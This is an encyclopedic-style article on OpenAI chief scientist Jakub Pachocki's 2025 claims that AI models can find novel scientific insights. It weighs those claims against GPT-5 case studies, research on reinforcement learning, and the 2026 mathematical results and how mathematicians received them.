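# Jakub Pachocki's 2025 interviews on AI and original scientific discovery

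## Who Jakub Pachocki is and where he made these claims

Jakub Pachocki, born in 1991, is a Polish computer scientist and the chief scientist of OpenAI, the company that makes ChatGPT. In 2025 he told the journal *Nature* and several podcasts that AI models could already come up with new, correct ideas and would soon do research on their own. He sees results inside OpenAI well before the public does. He also decides which directions its researchers pursue, so his forecasts partly reflect what OpenAI plans to do.

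### From programming contests to OpenAI

Pachocki comes from Gdańsk, Poland, and went to secondary school in nearby Gdynia, where a computer science teacher named Ryszard Szubartowski prepared pupils for programming contests. Each contest problem defines an input and an output, and entrants must write a program that produces the output from the input fast enough. In Before AGI's podcast *Jakub Pachocki and Szymon Sidor* (2025), he recalls spending about two months of every year at computer science camps. Sidor, a schoolmate who now also works at OpenAI, went to the same camps. Pachocki reached the final of the Polish olympiad in informatics six times and won silver at the international olympiad in 2009. In 2012 he won Google's Code Jam, and his University of Warsaw team won a gold medal at the world finals for students. He says he was drawn to how a task could look impossible for a computer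 until someone wrote a program that did it.

Theoretical computer science, the study of what computers can and cannot compute, seemed to Pachocki the natural continuation, and he took a doctorate in it at Carnegie Mellon University. He explains the choice in *Wewnętrzny monolog naszych maszyn! Moja droga* (2025), an interview on the Polish programme This is IT. An algorithm with a mathematical proof behind it may perform worse than rules of thumb on today's machines, but the guarantee will still hold on larger ones, so he reasoned that anyone looking 50 years ahead should care more about proofs than about current performance. Deep learning, the training of many-layered neural networks on data, did badly by that standard. It had begun to work for recognising images, but nobody could prove that training found the best settings for a network, and it was easy to imagine that progress would stop.

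As a student, Pachocki thought mastery of the board game Go was a distant milestone, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI's chief scientist Jakub Pachocki says there is evidence that AI models*, a news report of the *Nature* interview. DeepMind's program AlphaGo changed his mind when it beat one of the world's best players in 2016. Chess had not troubled him in the same way, because he understood how IBM's Deep Blue played it. The machine searched through enormous numbers of possible moves, guided by some hand-written rules. Go has far too many possible moves for that approach, and most people in the field had expected it to take many more years for a program to master the game.

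How AlphaGo won mattered to Pachocki as much as the win. He told Before AGI that he might have found it less compelling if someone had beaten Go with better hand-written rules. DeepMind instead guided the search with the kind of network others were using for vision. Pachocki began to wonder whether deep learning needed a theory first, or whether it was more like "a physical phenomenon that we need to understand", which one studies by experiment. He also told This is IT that a path to programming contests, and then to scientific papers, is much easier to imagine starting from a machine that learns to play games than from one that labels pictures. His 2025 claims about research extend this progression.

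Pachocki joined OpenAI in 2017, after postdoctoral work at Harvard. Wojciech Zaremba, an OpenAI co-founder, had been trying to recruit him and other people who did well in contests. Pachocki's first large project there was a system to play the video game Dota 2, later known as OpenAI Five. He and Sidor planned to scale up an existing algorithm with more computing power and learn from where it broke. It kept working, so they spent two years scaling it. By his account, simple methods with more computing power had twice gone further than he expected. That helps explain his later confidence, but it is the recollection of someone whose decisions worked out, and it is weak evidence of how far the next method will go.

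Pachocki later became director of research and led the development of GPT-4, a language model that OpenAI released in 2023. On 14 May 2024 OpenAI (2024) announced that he would succeed Ilya Sutskever as chief scientist. In OpenAI's *AGI progress, surprising breakthroughs, and the road ahead* (2025), an episode of the company's podcast, he described the job as "setting the research road map", which involves choosing the technical path the company bets on and the long-term research that supports it. He still held the post in September 2026, when he published an essay calling for "extreme caution" about the speed of AI development.

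### What a reasoning model is

Most of what Pachocki said in 2025 concerns reasoning models, which are language models that have learned to work through a problem in a long series of written steps, called a chain of thought, before answering. OpenAI makes these models in two stages.

In the first stage, pre-training, the model learns to predict very large amounts of text. To predict well, it has to learn a good deal about what the text describes. Pachocki calls the result a "world model", a kind of internal map. An early sign that this could happen came from OpenAI, where Alec Radford, Sutskever and a colleague trained a network on a large number of reviews without labelling which were favourable. The network still learned to distinguish positive reviews from negative ones, because that helped it predict the next piece of text. Pachocki regards this work as the real start of the GPT line.

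Pre-training alone gives a model a lot of knowledge but teaches it to imitate human reasoning. Asking GPT-4 to solve a mathematics problem step by step often improved its answer, but the model was largely reproducing how a person might approach the problem, since it had learned to "predict what a human would say". Pachocki told Before AGI that this might count as thinking, "but it is not their thinking". People think about a problem directly, without first asking how somebody else would think about it. A network also works quite differently inside from a brain, so there is no strong reason to expect human habits of thought to suit it best.

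The second stage is reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts tasks and the training process adjusts it towards what scores well. For a mathematics problem with a known answer, for example, the model writes out several attempts, a checker compares each final answer with the correct one, and the training process makes the kind of reasoning that led to right answers more likely. Repeated over many problems, this can move the model away from the human examples it started with. The score depends on the final answer, and Pachocki (2026) writes in *An Alien Mind* that OpenAI has tried to keep to a rule of not supervising the reasoning itself.

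In an older variant, reinforcement learning from human feedback, people score the model's answers. Companies used it to turn raw language models into usable assistants. According to The Decoder, Pachocki said that OpenAI uses both kinds of reinforcement learning for its reasoning models. Classic reinforcement learning works best where answers are clearly right or wrong, while human feedback can handle messier questions but does not scale as well. Scientific research contains both sorts of question, and a training method that depends on checkable answers has an advantage in mathematics and programming.

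OpenAI had its first convincing results in mid-2023, in a research project called RLSlow. Pachocki says that after many bug fixes, the models began to come up with their own ways of thinking. Researchers could still read the steps, which were in English, but they no longer looked like the ones training had started from. The first public model of this type, o1-preview, came out in September 2024, and o3 followed in 2025. These models can also do better by thinking for longer, and the computing power a model uses on a problem after training is called test-time compute.

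The phrase "their own way of thinking" describes the written reasoning that the researchers read, which may not include everything the network computes. By 2026, Pachocki himself was reporting that newer models had become much smarter even without written reasoning. He was also careful in his comments to *Nature*, calling what the models do "a form of reasoning" and adding that it need not be the same as the human kind.

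Pachocki questions whether pre-training and reinforcement learning should count as separate stages, and he resists the idea that the first supplies a model's knowledge and the second its thinking. He told *Nature* that reasoning models "don't learn how to think in a vacuum" but develop from a model that has already learned through pre-training. In the spring of 2025 he was working on how the two interact and how to combine them. The Decoder presented his view alongside a new paper suggesting that reasoning training adds no new capabilities and only helps a model apply what it already has. If that were generally true, the contents of pre-training would limit what a model could discover through any amount of reinforcement learning. Pachocki's remark doesn't settle the question, since a model that starts from pre-training can still develop capabilities beyond it.

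### The appearances of 2025

Pachocki spoke in public about these subjects at least eight times between May and October 2025. By date of publication, the appearances were:

- May: an interview with *Nature* about reasoning models, autonomous research and his changing idea of artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches or surpasses human abilities. Everything given here from that interview comes from The Decoder's report of it.
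- 31 July: an interview with *MIT Technology Review* about the direction of OpenAI's research, together with Mark Chen, the company's chief research officer.
- 31 July: *Before AGI*, with Sidor, on their careers, the origin of reasoning models and the prospect of automated researchers. The host was Aleksander Mądry, a computer scientist. As Mądry (2024), in *Before AGI*, explains, the podcast is about what should happen before AGI arrives.
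- 15 August: the OpenAI Podcast, with Sidor and the host Andrew Mayne, on what contest victories show about progress and how close the automation of discovery might be.
- 25 August: Berkeley RDI's *Jakub Pachocki* (2025), an eleven-minute talk on automating discovery for a research centre at the University of California, Berkeley.
- 25 September: a16z's *From Vibe Coding to Vibe Researching* (2025), with Chen, on the model GPT-5, the measurement of progress and the plan for an automated researcher. The hosts, Anjney Midha and Sarah Wang, are general partners of a16z, a venture capital firm.
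- 27 September: *This is IT*, in Polish, on his path into the field and on AI that does research.
- 28 October: an OpenAI livestream with Zaremba and Sam Altman, the chief executive. It was a presentation with questions from the audience. The Decoder's *OpenAI targets full scale autonomous AI researcher by early 2028* reports that Pachocki presented the research roadmap, including its target dates.

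### How reliable the record is

The website CEOInterviews.AI has transcripts of four of these conversations, but they contain obvious mistakes. The teacher Szubartowski is named correctly in the Polish interview but appears as "Chubovski" in *Before AGI* and "Szczerbiński" in the OpenAI Podcast. Zaremba appears as a co-founder of Dropbox. These errors barely affect the general sense of an answer, but they are a reason not to base an argument on a single word.

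The a16z transcript is worse because it uses only two labels, "Mark Chen" and "Interviewer", for four speakers. Some lines under "Interviewer" plainly come from someone at OpenAI, such as one about which tests of the models "are of particular interest to us". No line carries Pachocki's name, so safely attributing one to him requires checking the recording or a better transcript. Until then, a statement from that conversation can be attributed only to OpenAI's two research leaders together, and it is evidence of the company's thinking more than of his.

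The English text of *This is IT* is a translation, so the exact wording is not Pachocki's. The programme came out on 27 September 2025, but the conversation seems to be months older. The interviewer treats o1 as the biggest recent breakthrough, speaks of the Chinese company DeepSeek as a new rival, and asks about a recent leap on FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, all of which fits early 2025. The narrator mentions Pachocki's place on *Time*'s 2025 list of influential people in AI, which suggests that the producers added the narration later. No firm recording date is available, so it is uncertain which year Pachocki means when he makes a prediction for "the end of next year". The narration is also not fully reliable, since the narrator credits him with six top placings at international olympiads, apparently confusing these with his six Polish finals.

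The livestream's date is also unclear, though this is a smaller problem. A listing of the recording from OpenAI (2025) is dated 25 November, but *Quotes on OpenAI's timelines to automated research safety*, a post on the forum LessWrong, dates the broadcast to 28 October.

Pachocki speaks for a company that sells these models and needs a great deal of money to build the next ones. Few of his hosts had much reason to press him. OpenAI itself ran the August podcast and the October livestream, and Mayne, who hosted the podcast, had worked for the company. Mądry has been friends with Pachocki since before Pachocki joined OpenAI, and works with OpenAI himself. a16z discloses with its episode that it may hold investments in the companies discussed, and the company Campus AI sponsored the Polish episode. *Nature* and *MIT Technology Review* had no such ties to him or the product.

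None of this makes what he said false, and he did not always praise the models. He told This is IT that GPT was already smarter than people in some ways and "much dumber in many ways". He also said in that interview that OpenAI does not publish many scientific papers. Outsiders therefore often cannot examine the internal results he refers to until OpenAI releases a model or somebody publishes a proof.

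## Whether the models of 2025 could find something new

In May 2025 Pachocki told *Nature* that there was "significant evidence that the models are capable of discovering novel insights". A novel insight here is a correct idea that nobody knew before a model reached it. The Decoder's report of the interview gives no example, so its readers cannot tell whether he was thinking of something public or of results he had seen inside OpenAI.

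The claim is also modest, because a model that does something only occasionally is still capable of it. In that sentence, Pachocki does not say how often this happens, how much help the model needs or how valuable the ideas are. His caution that the models may not reason as humans do makes little difference in mathematics, since a reader can check a proof line by line whatever process produced it. It matters more in fields where checking an idea takes months of laboratory work.

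### Four meanings of "new"

People who argue about whether an AI has found something new often have different things in mind:

- **New to the user.** The person asking did not know it, although somebody else may have.
- **Absent from the literature.** Nobody had published it.
- **Reached by a new method.** The route to the answer is original, even if the answer is not.
- **Important to a field.** Specialists change what they believe or work on because of it.

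To fit Pachocki's phrase, an idea must at least be absent from the literature, which is hard to establish because nobody can search everything. *FrontierMath Erdős*, by Adamczewski and Bloom, summarises a spectrum described by the mathematician Terence Tao. At one end, the model reproduces a published solution that was in its training data. Towards the other end, it recombines known results and techniques in ways that can amount to legitimate research. Much human mathematics is also done this way, so an idea that recombines known results can still be new.

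Two cases from later in 2025 show how much the answer depends on what "new" means. Both involve GPT-5, which OpenAI released in August, so neither can be the evidence Pachocki had in May.

### A proof in convex optimization

On 20 August 2025 Sébastien Bubeck, a researcher at OpenAI, gave GPT-5 Pro a recent mathematics paper and asked it to improve the main theorem. The prompt and the resulting proof appear in a collection of case studies by Bubeck, Coester and colleagues (2025), *Early science acceleration experiments with GPT-5*.

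The theorem concerns gradient descent, a standard way to find the lowest point of a function *f* by taking repeated steps downhill. Each step follows the rule xₙ₊₁ = xₙ − η∇f(xₙ), where ∇f is the slope at the current point and η is the step size. Here *f* is convex, meaning bowl-shaped, and its slope changes at a rate of at most L. It is a classical result that the method converges if η is below 2/L.

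*Are Convex Optimization Curves Convex?* (2025), the paper Bubeck uploaded, deals with a different question about the same method, which is whether the curve of *f*'s value after each step is also convex. If it is, no step lowers *f* by more than the previous step did. Otherwise, progress can stall and then suddenly resume, which makes it hard to know when to stop. The first version, from March 2025, proved that the curve is convex for step sizes up to 1/L and showed that it can be non-convex for step sizes above 1.75/L. It left the range in between open.

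After about 17 minutes GPT-5 Pro had a proof that worked up to 1.5/L. Write Dₖ for the amount by which step k lowers *f*. The proof uses standard inequalities to find the least that Dₖ can be and the most that Dₖ₊₁ can be, and subtracts one from the other to get

Dₖ − Dₖ₊₁ ≥ (1.5/L − η)‖Δₖ‖²

where Δₖ is the change in slope between the two points. As long as η is at most 1.5/L, the right-hand side cannot be negative, so the improvements never grow from one step to the next. Bubeck checked the proof and found it correct.

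However, the human mathematicians had already posted a second version of their paper, which proved the result for step sizes up to 1.75/L. GPT-5's proof reached only 1.5/L, so its result was already in the literature. It does seem to have been new to the model. Bubeck chose the paper because the question was too recent to be in the training data, and he read the model's reasoning to make sure it had not searched the web. He presents the case as a rediscovery.

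GPT-5 deserves a little credit for its method. Its proof differs from the human proof of 1.75/L, which needs a clever weighting of several inequalities, but Bubeck describes GPT-5's proof as a more canonical variant of the argument in the paper's first version. As for importance, he estimates that some experts could have found the improvement in hours and most in a few days. The uploaded paper had also supplied the question, a first proof and a clear gap to close.

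Still, if the second version had not existed, GPT-5 would have produced a small, correct theorem that nobody had published. That reasonably supports the word "capable", although the evidence comes from an OpenAI employee testing his company's product. Bubeck adds that internal models able to think for a few hours derived 1.75/L from the question alone. He gives this claim only one sentence, and the human proof was public by then, so it is weaker evidence than the proof he printed.

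### The Erdős announcement

Paul Erdős, a Hungarian mathematician who died in 1996, left more than a thousand problems scattered across papers and letters. Thomas Bloom, a mathematician at the University of Manchester, lists them on a website and marks each as open or solved. In autumn 2025, Mark Sellke, a mathematician at OpenAI, and fellow mathematician Mehtaab Sawhney had GPT-5 search the internet for solutions to the problems marked open, and it found ten.

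Sellke described these as problems "listed as open". Kevin Weil, OpenAI's vice president for science, then wrote that GPT-5 had "found solutions to 10 (!) previously unsolved Erdős problems", as eWeek's *GPT-5's Math 'Breakthrough' Gets F-Minus for Hype* recounts. Bloom called the post "a dramatic misrepresentation". He explained that "open" on his site means only that he personally does not know of a paper that solves the problem, and GPT-5 had found papers he was unaware of. Weil deleted the post. Bubeck, who had also promoted the result, conceded that "only solutions in the literature were found", according to TechCrunch (2025), but maintained that searching the literature is hard.

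The ten solutions were therefore new only to the users and to Bloom. But some critics understated the work involved in finding them. Olson (2025) wrote in *OpenAI's 'Breakthrough' Is a Sobering Reality Check* that the model had "simply scraped answers off the internet", whereas the first-hand account by Bubeck and colleagues describes harder work. The paper that settles Problem 515 proves a more general theorem in different vocabulary and mentions neither Erdős nor his question. The answer to Problem 1043 is in a side comment in a 1961 paper, and most of the argument behind it is in an earlier paper in German. For a partial result on Problem 750, GPT-5 found a theorem about a slightly different question and supplied the missing step itself, which was easy but beyond an ordinary search engine.

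The same project also produced a result closer to what Pachocki claimed. On Problem 848, GPT-5 contributed a new idea that, together with earlier suggestions from three commenters on Bloom's site, allowed Sawhney and Sellke to settle the question. Bubeck and colleagues count this among four new mathematical results in their collection, all of which the human authors verified. Weil is a co-author, but the paper is worded far more carefully than his post and describes the contributions as "modest in scope but profound in implication". By November 2025, there was published evidence that GPT-5 had produced ideas absent from the literature, though it had expert guidance and the ideas were of limited importance.

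People continued to mistake known results for new ones. On Christmas Day 2025 Kevin Barreto, a Cambridge undergraduate, posted a proof of Erdős Problem 333 that he and his friend Liam Price had obtained from GPT-5.2. Within hours another user pointed out that Erdős himself had published a resolution in 1977. Quanta Magazine's *Why the Legendary Erdős Problems Are Falling to AI* (2026) reports that by 4 January the pair had a solution to Problem 728, and this time nobody could find an earlier one. Stronger evidence that AI could find something new came later in 2026, including the disproof of Erdős's unit distance conjecture in May and the October release of AI work on 372 open problems, described in *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026).

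### What reinforcement learning adds

A more general objection to Pachocki's claim is that reinforcement learning only brings out abilities the model gained in pre-training. The Decoder mentioned a paper making this argument alongside the interview but did not name it. It was probably *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, which Yue, Chen and colleagues published in April 2025.

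For their mathematics experiments, Yue and colleagues compared freely available models that had only been pre-trained with versions of the same models that had then undergone reinforcement learning on problems with checkable answers. Most were Qwen2.5 models with 7 to 32 billion parameters, the numbers that training adjusts.

The comparison uses pass@k, the share of problems for which at least one of a model's k separate answers is correct. Pass@1 is therefore ordinary accuracy. Larger values of k reveal problems that a model can solve but rarely does. For example, a model with a 2% chance of solving a problem on each attempt has about a 92% chance of solving it at least once in 128 attempts.

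With one attempt per problem, the models with reinforcement learning did better than those without it. With tens or hundreds of attempts, the models without it overtook them on all the mathematics benchmarks. On Minerva, the 32-billion-parameter model without reinforcement learning solved around 9% more of the problems when given 128 attempts at each. The researchers concluded that the training had made correct answers more likely but narrowed the range of problems the model could solve. The original models were also already likely to produce the reasoning that the trained models wrote.

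Lucky guesses do not account for much of this result on one set of school mathematics questions. A model that answers often enough may hit the right number by accident, so Yue and colleagues read the reasoning behind the hardest solved problems in the set. The original model had at least one sound chain of reasoning for 24 of its 25 problems, and the trained model for 23 of 25.

The finding bears only indirectly on Pachocki's claim. The models were small, and their training on school and competition problems was fairly short. Yue and colleagues limit their conclusion to current methods and suggest that training at larger scale, or with more interaction between model and environment, might do what these methods did not. The experiments also measured how many problems with known answers a model could solve, which does not show whether it could find anything new.

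A solution can be "already in the pre-trained model" without being known to people, because the model can write sentences and arguments that nobody has written before. As Yue and colleagues acknowledge, even choosing words at random would eventually produce a correct solution, given an astronomical number of attempts. To be useful, the right answer has to turn up within a realistic number of tries, as it did on their benchmarks, with k at 128 or 1,024. For an open research problem, it might turn up once in a million tries. Training that raised this to once in ten would add nothing new by the strictest reading of pass@k, but the model would then find an answer that it would otherwise, in practice, never find.

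At least one later paper, *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026), disputes the general conclusion in its title, for training that presents problems in a planned order. The two positions are compatible if a planned order is part of what the earlier methods lacked.

### How scientists responded

The scientists who commented in this period were mostly responding to claims by people other than Pachocki. In April 2025 Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, said that top scientists credited the models o3 and o4-mini with "legitimately good and useful novel ideas". *We'll Be Arguing for Years* (2025), a commentary from the American research institute RAND, replies to Brockman, but it applies to Pachocki too.

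Producing a correct new result is not especially hard, the commentary points out, because one can chain several well-known facts together and arrive at one nobody has written down. Finding a result that matters is much harder, and researchers judge what matters partly by taste and fashion. The author expected that for years some experts would call a model's ideas groundbreaking while others dismissed them as obvious, and that nobody would be able to say how much credit the model deserved. Problem 848, to which GPT-5, two mathematicians and three commenters contributed, fits that description well. The forecast that no indisputable breakthrough would come "any time soon" was less accurate. The author had named pure mathematics as the easiest place for one, and within a year leading mathematicians were praising the unit distance result without reservation.

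In *Advancing the Scientific Method with Large Language Models*, a perspective paper from May 2025, Zhang, Khan and colleagues argue that AI in general had so far had limited impact on fundamental science, which they define as the discovery of new principles or laws. This is compatible with what Pachocki said, since a model can find a new inequality without finding a new law of nature. They disagree with him more clearly about reasoning, a term they consider mostly undeserved by current language models.

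Scientific American's *What Does GPT-5 Have to Say about Black Holes* included outside scientists' comments on OpenAI's GPT-5 case studies. Prithviraj Ammanabrolu, a computer scientist at the University of California, San Diego, objected that the studies gave too little detail for others to repeat the experiments and did not examine what would have happened with a different approach. But he thought the abilities on display were "miles ahead" of those a year earlier. Ryan Foley, an astrophysicist at the University of California, Santa Cruz, had not seen a language model do anything as impressive in mathematics before, but said the tools still needed a lot of prompting.

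One of the case studies shows why the missing comparisons matter. The physicist Alex Lupsasca asked GPT-5 Pro for the symmetries of an equation that describes waves around a rotating black hole. It wrongly answered that there were only trivial ones. He then gave it an easier version in flat space, and after solving that, it solved the original. Lupsasca had already worked out the answer, so he knew that the first reply was wrong and that it was worth trying again, which a researcher facing an open question would not have known.

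Nikita Zhivotovskiy, a statistician at the University of California, Berkeley, contributed a case in which GPT-5 helped by finding related work. He and four colleagues had proved, without GPT-5, an unpublished theorem about choosing a small set of points that comes within a fixed factor of every point in a larger set. When he asked GPT-5 for related work, it pointed to a paper from 2000 about balancing several competing goals, which seemed so unrelated that he might have thought the model had made it up. The connection was real but new only to the user, and it led the mathematicians to a new result of their own, an extension of their theorem.

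## From contest problems to research in mathematics and other fields

In July 2025 an OpenAI model reached gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a yearly contest for secondary-school pupils. Pachocki saw results like this as a step towards AI that makes discoveries. His argument is spread over several interviews and rests on four claims:

1. Contest problems need little knowledge but hours of creative thought.
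2. Mathematicians discover theorems on the way to proving harder ones, so proving and discovering are not separate skills.
3. A well-defined problem becomes open-ended if it takes long enough to solve.
4. Models can spend far more test-time compute on problems that matter than they do now.

### What contest problems test

Pachocki told OpenAI's podcast that an olympiad is a constrained test that requires little knowledge but makes contestants think hard about one problem for an hour or more. Earlier language models knew a great deal but were bad at this kind of thinking, so olympiads were a natural target. The gold-medal model used no calculator or other tools, and Pachocki described the work as "fairly creative thinking, not about applying a formula".

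Someone has always solved a contest problem before the contestants see it. Contestants also know that the solution can be found in a few hours with school-level tools, which rules out most of what they might otherwise try. Meta's *Solving Open Research Problems Together* (2026) describes research as having "no answer key" and no guarantee that an approach will work. A researcher can spend years trying to prove a statement that turns out to be false.

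Meta's experience suggests that models can move from contest problems to research with help. After its models reached gold-medal level in five high-school olympiads in mathematics, physics and chemistry, the company worked with mathematicians who used its Muse Spark models on open problems and produced six research papers.

The First Proof challenge falls between contests and research because its problems were known to be solvable, but a model could not have learned the solutions from published papers. Mathematicians and theoretical computer scientists took the problems from their own daily work and allowed a week for answers. Pachocki discussed the challenge in March 2026 on the podcast Unsupervised Learning, in an episode that The Transcript Desk transcribed as *OpenAI's Chief Scientist on Continual Learning Hype, RL Beyond Code*. His colleague James Lee prompted a model that was still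 in training, and it solved some of the problems. One came from the field of Pachocki's doctorate, and he said he had seen the model reach ideas in about an hour that he would have been proud to have in a week or two.

Either Pachocki or Chen, OpenAI's two research leaders, also told a16z that contests are "real world markers for success in future research", because many of the best researchers did well in them. The transcript is faulty, so it is unclear which of them said this. The argument is weak when applied to models. People who win contests often have other qualities that help in research, such as curiosity and persistence, but a company can train a model for contest mathematics without giving it those qualities.

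Pachocki acknowledged much of this on OpenAI's podcast. He said that for GPT-4 and its predecessors, a benchmark score reflected a model's general ability. By 2025 companies could train models that were "disproportionately good at math" compared with their writing, so a model's high score in mathematics was weaker evidence of its other abilities. Contest scores were also saturating, since a contest can hardly measure further progress once a model ranks with the best entrants. He wanted to judge models by their usefulness and their ability to discover new insights.

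He told This is IT that models already did very well on the part of FrontierMath that resembles contests, but that it would "take a while" before they solved the much harder part.

### Whether proving and discovering are separate skills

The interviewer from This is IT asked whether models would find new theorems as well as proofs. Pachocki replied that people discover many theorems in order to prove other, harder ones, so "these aren't completely different problems". He said a task that takes many months is largely creative because it requires new hypotheses and a better understanding of the subject.

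This is convincing for intermediate results. Suppose a mathematician wants to prove a theorem T. She guesses that a simpler statement L is true and implies T, and then proves both guesses. L may be a real discovery, and a model that does the same has discovered something.

But she can also use T to judge whether L was worth finding. Somebody had to choose T first, and no proof can confirm that it was a good choice. Choosing well takes a sense of which questions other people will be able to build on, and a model could be excellent at finding L without that sense. Pachocki's wording in March 2026 allows for a difference between the two skills. He said that anyone using models to build something larger still needed an "overarching vision" to recognise which pieces fit together.

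### When a well-defined problem becomes open-ended

In the a16z interview, one of the two OpenAI guests contrasted a problem that takes an hour, for which there are only so many ideas to try, with a Millennium Prize problem. The Clay Mathematics Institute chose seven of these in 2000 and offered a million dollars for each. Each problem is stated exactly, but the solver has to work out which fields of mathematics might be relevant, whether physics offers any inspiration, and what programme of work to build around it.

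It is again unclear who was speaking, but Pachocki himself made the same argument in March 2026. He said that when a mathematics or coding problem takes a year, it is clear what would count as success, but deciding how to spend the first day is "a very open-ended problem". He concluded that long tasks are difficult for many of the same reasons as tasks that are hard to evaluate.

A year of work on a mathematics problem can end in a proof that a person or a computer can check, but a year of work on a legal strategy or a theory of disease may not produce anything so conclusive. This matters for training because reinforcement learning needs a score. A model that learned to manage long mathematical projects would have been scored reliably on each finished one, and its skill might not carry over to fields without such reliable scores. Pachocki said that models would have to learn to evaluate partial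 progress. He reported "very encouraging signs" from reinforcement learning in more general fields but gave no figures.

### How much computing power to spend

At OpenAI's October 2025 livestream, Pachocki estimated from contest results that models could handle tasks that take people about five hours. He expected to extend this partly by letting models think for longer, and said there were still "orders and orders of magnitude" to go. For scientific breakthroughs, he said, "you should be okay using entire data centers". In August, he had argued that a discovery can justify far more computing power than one user would buy, because it is useful to many people.

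More thinking time helps only if the model has some chance of reaching the right idea and can recognise it. In mathematics, a programming language called Lean helps with recognising correct ideas, since a computer can check every step of a proof written in it. But no amount of computing can verify a new idea about a disease if the necessary observations do not exist.

### The mathematical results of 2026

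The first major test came in May 2026, when an internal OpenAI model disproved Erdős's unit distance conjecture. The conjecture, from 1946, concerns the largest number of pairs among n points in a plane that can be exactly one unit apart. For example, n points spaced one unit apart in a row give n − 1 such pairs.

A square grid can do better with the right spacing. The number 65 is a sum of two squares in two ways, 1² + 8² and 4² + 7². In a grid with spacing 1/√65, a point is therefore one unit from the point 1 step across and 8 up, and from the point 4 across and 7 up. A point well inside the grid has 16 neighbours at this distance, counting all directions. Some larger numbers are sums of two squares in more ways, so larger grids can give each point more neighbours. The number of pairs one unit apart then grows slightly faster than n.

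Erdős conjectured that no arrangement could do much better, which is usually taken to mean that for any ε > 0, the number of pairs stays below n^(1+ε) once n is large enough. The best proven upper limit, a constant times n^(4/3) from 1984, was much higher. Disproving the conjecture required showing that, for some fixed δ > 0, there are arrangements of arbitrarily many points with more than n^(1+δ) pairs. Nobody had improved substantially on Erdős's grids in 80 years. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI shifts the boundary of automated reasoning* (2026), nine outside mathematicians verified the proof. The result was absent from the literature and important to its field, unlike the modest results disputed in 2025.

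On 8 September OpenAI published a solution to a Millennium Prize problem. The Navier–Stokes equations describe the motion of fluids, and the problem asks whether a flow that starts out smooth always stays smooth. Live Science's *Why would you ruin your career?* (2026) reports that about 10,000 AI agents found the solution in 88 hours. The computer-checked proof shows that the equations can "blow up", producing infinite speeds, under a smooth outside force. If every agent ran the whole time, they worked for a combined total of about 100 years, which is close to what Pachocki had in mind when he spoke of data centres.

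Credit for the method is disputed, according to Live Science and KDnuggets's *Did AI Just Solve One of Mathematics' Biggest Problems?* (2026). The mathematician Tristan Buckmaster says OpenAI took up the method after hearing of his unpublished work with Levent Alpöge of Anthropic, a rival AI company. OpenAI denies having seen that work and says the prompts Buckmaster gave its coding tool over the previous two months could not have influenced its model.

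The dispute matters to Pachocki's argument because having to choose an approach supposedly makes a Millennium Prize problem open-ended. If Buckmaster is right, people had already done an important part of choosing the approach for the agents. He and Alpöge went further in November with a heavily AI-assisted proof of blow-up without outside force, as Terence Tao describes in *Unforced Euler singularity, unforced Navier-Stokes singularity* (2026).

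OpenAI had started training the model behind its Navier–Stokes result on 28 August. By 21 September the model had also resolved more than 100 long-standing open problems, according to OpenAI's *Advisory Group on Mathematics and Artificial Intelligence*. On 6 October the company released 722 papers covering 372 of the roughly 4,000 problems it had given the model, according to TechSpot's *OpenAI publishes 722 AI-generated math papers as researchers challenge its closed model*. Leech and colleagues put the share of the 372 problems solved in full at 63%, with special cases solved in another 27%. That makes about 234 full solutions, or roughly 6% of the problems attempted. Within four days of the release, OpenAI had withdrawn three proofs and repaired 14 others.

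These results needed surprisingly little computing power. The average one took the equivalent of about three hours of thinking by ChatGPT Pro, the most powerful version of the product, according to OpenAI's *Sharing AI progress in mathematics*. Most came from a single prompt to a single agent, Dent (2026) reports in *OpenAI just posted hundreds more results on major math problems*. The average leaves out failed attempts, so the whole project used more computing power than the figure suggests. Even so, for most of these problems, a better model seems to have mattered more than a huge amount of computing power for each one.

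In *Quantifying the mathocalypse* (2026), the LessWrong user djbinder ranks open problems by how often papers mention them and finds that 32 of the top 100 were resolved in the six months to early December 2026, more than in the whole period from 1992 to 2025. Among the top 300 problems, only a fifth of AI results were counterexamples like the unit distance result, compared with a quarter of human results over the past decade.

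So mathematics went much as Pachocki had expected, with important research results arriving within a year of the olympiad gold. The sequence alone does not prove that contest skill carried over to research. Gary Marcus (2026), in *Complementary remarks from Gary Marcus and Terence Tao*, complained that OpenAI had not described the new system's architecture or training, or how it used Lean. He thought it might be a real step towards AGI, or merely "a clever leveraging of Lean and synthetic data in a verifiable domain". He also wrote that the failure rate was unknown, although OpenAI had released the number of problems attempted. But he was right that the results could not show how well the system would work outside mathematics. They are also little evidence of whether models can choose worthwhile questions, because the best-known results answered questions that people had already posed.

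### How mathematicians received the results

Some mathematicians had no doubt about the quality of the best work. Alex Kontorovich, chair of mathematics at Rutgers University, said of one October proof, "If a human did this, it would be an instant Fields Medal" (The Straits Times, *‘Breathtaking’, ‘devastating’*, 2026). The Fields Medal is the best-known prize in mathematics.

The computer scientist Scott Aaronson wrote in *The Mathocalypse* (2026) that he knew of no direct practical use for any of the results, but he expected some uses to follow if mathematicians came to understand the new ideas in the papers. He also reported that the Association for Human Mathematics had condemned the release, partly because mathematicians had not asked for the work. Aaronson disagreed and stressed that the group did not speak for the profession.

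The papers were hard to understand. In an article in The Conversation, a passage of which theHigherGeometer (2026) posted on Mastodon, Melissa Lee of Monash University described a senior colleague who tried to read the solution to one of his favourite problems. He found it so unintelligible that as a journal editor he would have put it "straight into the bin". Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI maths release*, reports that mathematicians advising OpenAI called the release "The beginning, not the completion".

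OpenAI took a similar view when it announced three more results on 26 October, in harmonic analysis, complexity theory and quantum field theory. OpenAI's *Working with academic communities to build scientific understanding* describes the three manuscripts as "a form of raw research data". The company asked outside experts to organise groups that would turn the manuscripts into scientific understanding. Pachocki had said that the creative work a model must do to solve a hard problem includes building understanding. OpenAI was relying on people to make these results intelligible to the field, though a model may well need some understanding to find a proof.

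Younger mathematicians were worried about their careers even before the October releases. For *Early Career Researcher Responses to AI in Math*, MIT researchers Brandenberger, Mularczyk and Woodruff (2026) surveyed 268 graduate students and postdocs at nearly 60 institutions. About 70% said their chance of staying in academic mathematics had fallen over the previous couple of months. Almost all respondents answered before 6 October, so the figure mostly reflects earlier events, such as the Navier–Stokes announcement.

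### Medicine and other sciences

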